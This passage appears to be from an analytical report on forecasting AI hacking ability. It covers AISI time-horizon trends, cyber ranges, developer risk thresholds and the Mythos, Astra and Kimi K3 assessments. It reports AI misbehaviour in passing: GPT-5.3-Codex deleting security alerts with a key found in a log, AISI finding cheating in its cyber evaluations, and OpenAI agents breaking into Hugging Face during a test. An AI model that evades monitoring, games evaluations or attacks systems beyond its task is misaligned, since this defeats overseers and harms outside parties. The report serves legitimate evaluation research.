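AISI refitted the curve with each model left out in turn to test whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one of them. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth of between 5.3-fold and 7.6-fold a year. This range is narrow for a trend based on so few models, and it is well below eight months.

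But leaving out models can't reveal errors in the tasks, because every model attempts the same ones. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for them. If those six take twice as long as AISI thinks, the newest models' horizons would rise and the trend would steepen, because the older models failed those tasks anyway and their horizons would barely change. If the six tasks are shorter than AISI thinks, the trend would flatten.

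The results of all three studies are easier to compare side by side:

| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Mostly estimates made with AI help | Calibrated by ten professionals | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on puzzles | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Reliability | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Example horizon | 6 minutes, best models of mid-2025 | 3.2 hours, Opus 4.6 | 16 minutes, Sonnet 4.5 |
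| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

AISI's 16 minutes and Lyptus's 3.2 hours conflict less than they seem to, because Opus 4.6 is a newer model and an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one (about a sixth as long in the invented example).

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, close to its own estimate for hacking. The agreement is reassuring but isn't fully independent evidence, because METR, Lyptus and AISI all test models from the same few developers and use the same kind of curve. If human time is a misleading measure of difficulty for AI, all of their estimates could be wrong in the same way. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

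### Testing old and new models together

Nobody had run these hacking tests continuously since 2019, so Peters and Lyptus recovered the earlier part of the trend by running old models, years after their release, on the same tasks as the new ones. AISI also covered 18 months of releases in one study by comparing seven models on its cyber ranges. A vendor that has published only a snapshot could still turn it into a trend by running a few older models under the same conditions.

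Older models can be tested only while they remain available. By 2025, Peters could no longer access GPT-4 or early Claude and Gemini models because their developers had withdrawn them. GPT-2 was still available only because anyone could download it. Peters warned that such withdrawals would prevent public researchers from using the method, and hoped that AI developers would give safety researchers access to archived models. Open models avoid this problem, but they have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, so a trend based only on open models would describe a different group of models.

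Testing old models late also introduces some bias. Today's scaffolds suit today's models, and Peters found that the oldest models could not use them at all. Task selection matters too, because AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, so those tasks can't distinguish the models of 2023 from those of 2024. An evaluator who tests each model when it comes out can at least adapt the set-up to it and keep the results after the model is no longer available. AISI has been able to do this since it began testing in November 2023.

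### Booz Allen's test of 18 models

Booz Allen's first Cyber Weapon Index was a careful test of 18 American and Chinese models at a single date. Booz Allen gave the models an attacker's machine and had them attack a defended company-style network, with and without a stolen password. It scored them using the network's own logs, repeated the runs and added no scaffolding. It also tested whether the models could find weaknesses in compiled software, which is harder to read than source code. A model's index is the average of its scores for finding weaknesses and for progressing through the network.

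Claude Mythos scored 80, Grok-4.5 came second with 49, and the lowest score was 4. Four models gained full control of the network in at least some conditions, but only Mythos did so reliably. Because the models were tested under identical conditions, the results are good evidence of which were more capable attackers in that set-up. The comparison is better controlled in this respect than Forescout's, which spans two years.

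Booz Allen then predicted that most models would be able to carry out a whole attack within six months. The ranking doesn't support that date, because a test at one time shows how many points the other models were behind Mythos but not how many points models gain per month. Scores for earlier models from the same developers would have helped. For example, if Opus 4.5 had scored 15 and Opus 4.6 had scored 25, readers could have begun to judge whether Opus 4.8's score of 36 was part of a steady climb. Booz Allen's later tests of newer models may show how fast scores are rising.

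The index would still be an awkward scale for measuring growth. Eight of the 18 models scored zero for finding weaknesses, so that part of the test can't be used to rank them. Almost every model failed on the difficult software weakness and many did well on the planted one, so the test has little of intermediate difficulty.

The prediction might also come true if attackers build better scaffolds, the specialized software that helps a model carry out attacks. Weaker models could then complete whole attacks without any new model release. Booz Allen found that a Claude Sonnet model with such software rivalled Mythos, even though Claude Sonnet 5 had scored only 13 without it. How fast this happens would depend on engineering, and a ranking of models without scaffolds gives little indication of that speed.

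Scattered snapshots can still show that AI hacking ability is rising, as Forescout's repeated test did for its four tasks. Several such comparisons, from companies with different tools and targets, leave little doubt that it is rising.

Getting a growth rate from success rates is much harder, even when the tasks and conditions stayed the same. Suppose the success rate on tasks of one length rises from 20% to 50% in a year. By the logistic formula, *θ* must have risen by ln 4 / *a*. If *a* is 0.55, as in the invented example, that is 2.5 doublings, so the horizon doubled every 4.8 months. If *a* is 1.1, it is only 1.26 doublings, or one every 9.5 months. The same success rates fit both values of *a*, and only results on tasks of several known lengths can show which is right.

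Most vendors have never published human times for their tasks, but some may be able to. If XBOW recorded how long its five pentesters took to solve each of the 104 tasks in 2024, and can still run some models from that year, it has much of what it needs to calculate a time horizon.

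## How well the trends predicted, and what happened when tests ran out

A growth rate helps with forecasting only if later models roughly follow it. Two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed so far above AISI's trend that AISI's tasks could barely measure them. AISI then built harder tests, and by December 2026 models had solved the hardest of those too.

### AISI's trend as a forecast

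Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. Getting from there to eight hours takes

log₂(480/16) = log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 doublings.

At AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, a model would reach eight hours after 23 months, in August 2027. At AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, it would take 39 months, until December 2028.

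Mythos Preview came out seven months after Sonnet 4.5. It solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more every time, within the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. If these results amount to an eight-hour horizon, it had doubled every 1.4 months since Sonnet 4.5.

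That comparison is probably too hard on the trend, because Sonnet 4.5 is a poor place to start. AISI fitted its curve to the most capable model at each date, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking. The curve may therefore have been well above 16 minutes in September 2025. But to reach eight hours by April 2026 at 4.7 months per doubling, it would have had to start at

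480 / 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 171 minutes,

which is more than ten times Sonnet 4.5's horizon.

Solving six long tasks is also limited evidence that a model can reliably solve tasks of that length. A model with an 80% chance on each task would solve all six about 26% of the time, and a model with a 61% chance would still do it 5% of the time. Repeated runs don't help much, because they measure how reliably the model solves these six tasks, not how it would do on other long ones. A model's horizon also comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so failures on shorter tasks lower it.

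A later estimate suggests that this matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from around the start of July 2026, puts the 80% horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Going from 16 minutes to two hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about 14 months at the February rate. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were still the best models, the increase took about seven months. A curve that stood at 43 minutes in September 2025 would have predicted the two hours exactly.

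So the size of the miss is uncertain, and the two-hour figure is hard to compare with the 16 minutes because it came from a different way of fitting the curve. But wherever Sonnet 4.5 stood, AISI could compare the new models with its fitted curves, and it found that both models substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend as well as the eight-month one.

AISI called the curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Checking the curve against later results is still worthwhile, because a growth rate that stops holding within three months is of little use for planning.

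The errors were also all underestimates of progress. AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and the next leading models then outpaced the new estimate too. Lyptus Research had already found the two newest models it tested above both of its fitted lines. These errors aren't fully independent, but they gave anyone planning around the published rates reason to allow for faster progress than the central estimate.

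Software trends broke less clearly than hacking trends. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's results shortened AISI's estimate of the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. One model has limited influence on a trend fitted to many, so this small change doesn't show that Mythos Preview was ordinary at software. But it does mean that the software trend, which had closely matched AISI's hacking trend, gave little warning that hacking scores would jump.

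Nobody can score Peters's 2025 trend against Lyptus's later horizons, because the human times, tasks and budgets all changed between the two studies.

### How AISI's tasks ran out

A time horizon can be calculated only if a model fails more often as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 19 of 20 tasks at every length from four minutes to 12 hours. The fitted curve is flat at 95% and never falls to 80%, so the results show that the model can do nearly all the tasks in the set but can't be used to calculate an 80% horizon.

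AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and the newest models had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks. AISI could therefore put a rough lower limit on their time horizons but could say little about the upper limit. Even on the trend of doubling every 4.7 months, a time horizon would have grown from eight hours to 12 in less than three months.

The 2.5-million-token cap kept the measurement going a little longer, because models still failed some tasks under it. But some of those failures happened because the models ran out of tokens, so the horizon was becoming partly a measure of how efficiently a model used tokens.

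AISI later found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the budget needed for the longest solvable tasks grows 3.4-fold to 5.9-fold in a year, unless models start using fewer tokens. A fixed cap then becomes more restrictive each year, cutting off the longest tasks first. Individual tasks follow this pattern only loosely. Mythos Preview solved a 12-hour task within 2.5 million tokens, although AISI's rule of thumb puts even an hour-long task in the millions.

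The token cap also affected the estimated growth rate. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the lower-budget rate were still one doubling every 4.7 months, the higher-budget rate would be one every 2.9 months, and growth over a year would be 17-fold instead of 5.9-fold. A forecast based on AISI's original trend could therefore badly underestimate what a well-funded attacker would have a year later, even if that trend continued exactly.

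The 14-hour estimate also needs some caution because it is longer than the longest task AISI had described in May, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and can produce a finite estimate where an ordinary fit would fail. The estimate may be reasonable, but results from a few tasks lasting 20 or 40 hours would be much better evidence.

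Saturation also hides differences between models. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, so a large gap in their ability to write exploits was hard to see. Some evaluators had also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. A trend chart with one point per model name would miss the difference between the two versions.

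### Cybench: a forecastable score

By the end of 2025, Cybench, an academic set of 40 puzzles from real hacking contests, was nearly too easy to measure further progress. The scores AI developers reported rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Governments also used Cybench. US AISI (2024), the American counterpart of the UK institute, tested OpenAI's o1 on it in December 2024.

In November 2025, a forecaster could have extended this series in at least two ways. A straight line, which rises 72 points in about 20 months, or 3.6 points a month, would reach 100% in April 2026. Extending the odds of success, which fits the logistic formula better, would give 92% in the same month. The odds had risen 41-fold, from 10/90 to 82/18, doubling about every 3.7 months.

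The two forecasts differ by eight points, or about three puzzles. If progress suddenly slowed to half its previous pace, the odds method would give 88% instead of 92%, a difference of less than two puzzles. So near the top of the scale, a forecaster can predict the score quite accurately and still be wrong by a factor of two about the speed of progress.

The rise is compatible with a wide range of growth rates. If *a*, the steepness of the time-horizon curve, is 0.55, the horizon doubled every three months. If *a* is 1.1, it doubled every six months. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months lies between the two, so the Cybench results are consistent with it but don't confirm it. Puzzles leaking into training data and better scaffolds could also have contributed to the rise.

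Other tests ran out later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of hacking ability. The model also averaged 100% on Irregular's single-skill tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scores for avoiding detection rose by only one point. An average over all of Irregular's tasks would have hidden that difference, and avoiding detection is likely to matter a great deal against a company that watches its network.

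### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI also tracked models on cyber ranges, which were harder to exhaust. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The results suggest that the jump in spring 2026 was not just a quirk of six long tasks. With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. AISI reported in May that a newer version finished in six of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer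 part of that range.

Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Opus 4.6, which came out only two months earlier. On the same range with 10 million tokens, a gain of about eight steps had taken 18 months of releases. Dividing steps by months doesn't give a meaningful growth rate, because the budgets differ and the steps are not equally hard.

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the best models or showing trends. That summer, models still had some room to improve on The Last Ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, reports that the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, completed it once. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3.

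AISI responded by building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The simulated company does sensitive research and has separate systems for its corporate, management and research parts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Each model started with a network connection but no company login, and had to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in the research part of the company.

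Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs, and both articles give the typical time and cost:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

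Besides switching off the models' safeguards, AISI ran the test under conditions that made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

- Software on the machines could block suspicious activity, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A typical attack lasted 15 hours or more, which would have given a security team time to react.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The models' goal was to obtain a login secret, so this may have mattered.
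- A mistake in the router's settings let a model fake connections from inside the network. It could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.

The router mistake makes the runs poor evidence about whether the models could get into such a network from outside. It can't easily explain why the newer models did better if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same mistake and still failed. Zorz notes that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could have improved the results, so the test may understate the models' abilities in some ways while making the attack too easy in others.

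The models solved the range sooner than AISI had expected. The test gave a clear result for the Astra models but showed almost nothing about the rate of progress, because success went from none to all in one step. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 belonged to a new, faster trend, a question AISI had left open in May.

Time and cost can still distinguish models when success rates no longer do. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and its typical solution cost 2.6 times less, although the models came out only about two months apart. Both measures are imperfect because they also depend on OpenAI's servers and prices, but they don't stop at 100% as success rates do. AISI could keep using Zero Energy to measure how cheap such an attack becomes.

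### Replacing tests without losing the trend

XBOW's scores fell from 85% to 25% when it moved to harder targets. Results on different targets aren't comparable, so AISI faces the same problem whenever it replaces a test, even though it is motivated by safety. It helps to keep some old tasks and test some models on both the old and the new ones.

AISI has kept results on its shorter tasks comparable over time. The full set had grown to 96 tasks by July 2026, but AISI used 70 of them to compare open and closed models so that it could include older results. It then repeated the comparison on all 96 with a larger budget, and each open model still matched the same closed models. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from between six and ten months to between four and seven, a finding that depends on being able to compare new results with older ones.

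The link between the ranges is weaker. Under the logistic formula, a model that solves a range in some attempts and fails in others gives a fairly precise estimate of how hard that range is for it. A model that always fails or always succeeds shows only that the range is well beyond its ability or well within it. All three models with results on Zero Energy either always failed or always succeeded, so their results can't show how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

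XBOW's link between its 2025 and 2026 benchmarks is better in this narrow respect, because GPT-5 solved part of each, but XBOW did not document what else changed. AISI's documentation is much better, but no model partly solved both its easier ranges and its hardest. AISI has built a series of harder ranges since April, of which Zero Energy is the hardest. Ranges of intermediate difficulty could link the easier ranges to the hardest if AISI runs the same models on several of them.

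New tests also bring new flaws, and when each year's range has a different one, the differences can look like progress or decline. If AISI had kept one flawed range for three years, the flaw would have helped every model and might have had little effect on the trend. Models can also exploit such flaws. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator has to check how a model reached the goal before counting a success.

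The pace of progress makes replacement expensive. Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than one doubling at AISI's February rate. If a new test takes five months to build and should last a year after that, its tasks must be about

2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12 times

as long as the best models' current horizon. Starting from the July estimate of 14 hours, that means tasks of about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks. AISI had only a few human timings even for its six longest tasks, and paying several experts to spend a month on each new one would cost far more.

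Adding defenders would make tests more realistic but harder to repeat. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future assessments probably need people who can detect and counter an attack, and that the results would then depend on those people's skill. A team that has seen five AI attacks will probably be better prepared for the sixth. AISI could instead use the same automated defences for years, but they would gradually stop resembling what companies use. Testing each new model against both the old and current defences would separate progress in attack from progress in defence, but would cost about twice as much.

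### Who saw the acceleration first

Some companies and independent researchers published signs of rapid progress before AISI published its revised trend. XBOW reported GPT-5's large gain in August 2025. Armadin, a company that tests security with AI agents, had given up on public benchmarks by late 2025. Its co-founder David Slater said its agents beat all of them within four weeks and that the team considered the benchmarks "totally saturated" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

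*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) described agents that had built over 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Sean Heelan, an independent researcher, concluded that the number of tokens a group could afford might soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employed.

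The order changes somewhat depending on whether one counts from the date of a finding or the date of its publication:

| Finding | When its makers had it | When they made it public |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's GPT-5 result | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Armadin's view of public benchmarks | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
| Heelan's exploit experiments | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| AISI's 4.7-month doubling time | February 2026 | May 2026 |
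| Lyptus's 5.7-month doubling time | By April 2026 | April 2026 |

XBOW's and Heelan's results were available months before either revised trend, and they were useful warnings that models had become much more capable. But they couldn't show that progress was accelerating, which requires comparable results from at least three dates. Heelan tested recent models at a single time. XBOW's result was one large step, which can occur even at a constant rate of growth if developers release new models at irregular intervals.

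Armadin's experience is even weaker evidence. AI will eventually beat an easy test whether progress is fast or slow, and the company's agents combined models with its own engineering. Slater told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that existing tests covered only the "most bare bones fundamentals" and were very far from measuring whether an AI could do something dangerous in a real environment.

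The right warnings are also easier to pick out afterwards. Forescout concluded in 2025 that AI-driven hacking was not yet an imminent danger, and OpenAI's tests that August found GPT-5 about equal to o3. A policymaker reading both the warnings and these findings at the time would have had trouble knowing which to believe.

AISI's series could show a change in the rate, but the public learned of it late. AISI published the 4.7-month estimate in May 2026 and reported in the same post that two newer models had already beaten it. AISI is part of the UK government, so officials could have known in February, but companies deciding how quickly to strengthen their defences had to wait until May. Before then, Heelan's experiments and AISI's March study with Irregular on larger token budgets were among the better public signs that older estimates were too low.

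## Thresholds, and what governments and developers acted on

OpenAI and Anthropic had each limited access to a model's hacking abilities before AISI published its 4.7-month doubling time in May 2026, and neither company based its decision on a growth rate. OpenAI acted in February, after GPT-5.3-Codex passed a set of warning tests. Anthropic acted in April, after Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits, which the company's previous model had almost never done.

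### From a threat to a commitment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from threat scenarios, which describe how a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each scenario, OpenAI sets a capability threshold and commits to a response.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in real operations. The worry is that criminals could launch far more of the attacks they already carry out. OpenAI has committed to having safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards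 during development, and it must halt further work until it has specified adequate ones.

This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI repeated the High definition in February 2026, and in May it wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

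Directly testing whether a model meets the High definition would require attacking real organizations, so OpenAI uses "canary thresholds", which are scores that any High model should be able to reach on easier tests. Missing one of these scores is evidence that a model is below High, but a model that reaches them all may still be below High.

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the thresholds of several developers, including these three:

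| Developer | Level | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | No named level | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, framework version 3.0 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

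A model that couldn't carry out an attack alone but made every skilled hacker five times as productive would probably meet Anthropic's threshold, because enhancing attacks is enough. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold would require an estimate of how much harm the extra productivity would cause. OpenAI's threshold is harder to apply, because its definition is about bottlenecks but both of its examples involve automation. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection, arguing that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automated their work.

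Very few of the thresholds contain a number. One exception is the threshold set by Magic, which builds AI coding models. It includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new weaknesses or break critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that developers can tell when they are getting close. They also criticize many existing thresholds for relying only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios.

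### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" level

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently. It chose one test for each of these skills, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

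GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the first test, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, requires a model to find and exploit known kinds of weakness in web applications without seeing the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it, up from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be rated High. If OpenAI based that decision on CVE-Bench alone, the threshold lay between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so that 3-point difference is about three successes in 102 runs. If the runs were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

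The clearest improvement came on OpenAI's own cyber range, a set of 15 simulated attacks. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Four of the scenarios were new, and OpenAI ran two of the older models on those as well:

| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | not tested | 7 |
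| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 |

These results come close to a trend, but that trend would not have predicted the last row. Results did not improve across the three earlier models, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more of the older scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had also repaired a flaw in one older scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed and GPT-5.3-Codex failed, so the two models may not have faced the same task.

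The passing rule was also lenient. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). That is sensible for a warning test, which should miss as little as possible, but passing is weak evidence that a model can attack reliably.

OpenAI's stronger evidence was how GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. In one new scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and break in. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model failed the scenario.

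Irregular's tests for OpenAI produced less alarming results. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, and 53% on evading detection. But it completed none of the long scenarios, because it could not keep its reasoning coherent across several stages. In *Model Evaluation*, Irregular judged the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, neither of which OpenAI had treated as High. GPT-5.2 had scored higher on network attacks (100%) and on finding and exploiting weaknesses (80%), though in a different scaffold.

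The model could have reached High despite failing every long scenario. Those failures are evidence against its being able to automate whole attacks on hardened targets. But a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses, which it might do without completing a long attack. Neither set of tests could rule out this ability.

OpenAI labelled the model High as a precaution, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not exclude it. Irregular likewise described the label as "a conservative deployment posture". The label might put some legitimate users through unnecessary checks, but if the model was High, leaving the label off could have given attackers a tool that nobody was monitoring.

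Two months earlier, OpenAI had acted on a trend. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI pointed to the rise in its capture-the-flag score from 27% in August to 76% in November and expected models to "continue on this trajectory". OpenAI began to plan and test as though each new model could be High, although the canary tests determined which model got that label. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the professional puzzle score then did not change between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. But the planning was still useful because OpenAI's safeguards took months to build.

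A longer series of measurements might have shown whether GPT-5.2-Codex deserved the label too. The decision would still have required judgement, because a larger token budget more than tripled GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon in Lyptus's tests, enough to move it across a threshold.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted defenders to start fixing important software before similar models became widely available.

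Carlini, Cheng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn weaknesses it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026).

Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once in about 7,000 runs and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

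The other evidence came from previously unknown vulnerabilities. The researchers had Mythos Preview look for these because it had mostly saturated the older benchmarks and because a model might have memorized the solution to a known vulnerability. It found some in every major operating system and browser. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

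The stated basis for restricting Mythos Preview was therefore a set of results for one model, with one or two older models as a baseline. The crash test could have supplied a longer trend because Anthropic runs it regularly, but the restriction could be justified without one. A trend in exploit writing might even have been reassuring beforehand, because a month earlier Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them.

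Rerunning the test on the older model, Opus 4.6, mattered more than a long series of results would have. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, and without that result readers could not have told whether the newer model's 181 successes came from a better model or an easy test.

Outsiders could check only part of this at the time, because over 99% of the weaknesses were still unpatched. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished findings, which will let readers confirm later that it already had them. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. That agreement is evidence of the reports' quality, but it doesn't show how hard the weaknesses were to find.

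### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's decisions about Astra followed the same pattern. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI, rather than the US government, decided to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

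On September 1, OpenAI went further in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said that Astra met the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen those weaknesses in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and also used two previously unknown weaknesses. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

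These demonstrations are much closer to OpenAI's definition than a puzzle score is. But the definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described two such targets in detail. It is a matter of judgement whether two successes imply many, but treating the model as Critical was the cautious choice.

Work on Astra that met the stricter security rules continued, so the response was not a complete halt. OpenAI also monitored every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the use being monitored. By September 1 it considered the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged whether its own safeguards met the standard, which is a general weakness of voluntary commitments.

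Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the incident, and the break-in mattered at least as much to that pause as any test score or trend.

### The UK and US assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 posed a different problem for governments because nobody could recall the model or enforce its safeguards once its weights, the files needed to run it, were public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment on July 23.

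*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines test results at one date with a trend. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

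The trend chart combines many benchmarks on a common difficulty scale, where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the chart as showing both American and Chinese models climbing since early 2025. But Kimi K3's own position rests on ExploitBench alone. If its score were a simple success rate, going from 24% to 32% would raise the odds by a factor of 1.49, which is

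400 × log₁₀(1.49) ≈ 69 points.

With 41 pass-or-fail tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 8-point difference. The result on The Last Ones makes it more credible that Kimi K3 really was better than GLM-5.2. Either test is enough, without the chart, to show the much larger gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Their assessment did not trigger a committed response, because neither government had set a threshold that applied to the model. The assessment's practical value was that defenders could learn from it what would soon be available to anyone.

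The NCSC's 2026 call for stronger defences was also meant for defenders, and its title referred to "a major step change" in ability rather than a growth rate.

### From a score to expected harm

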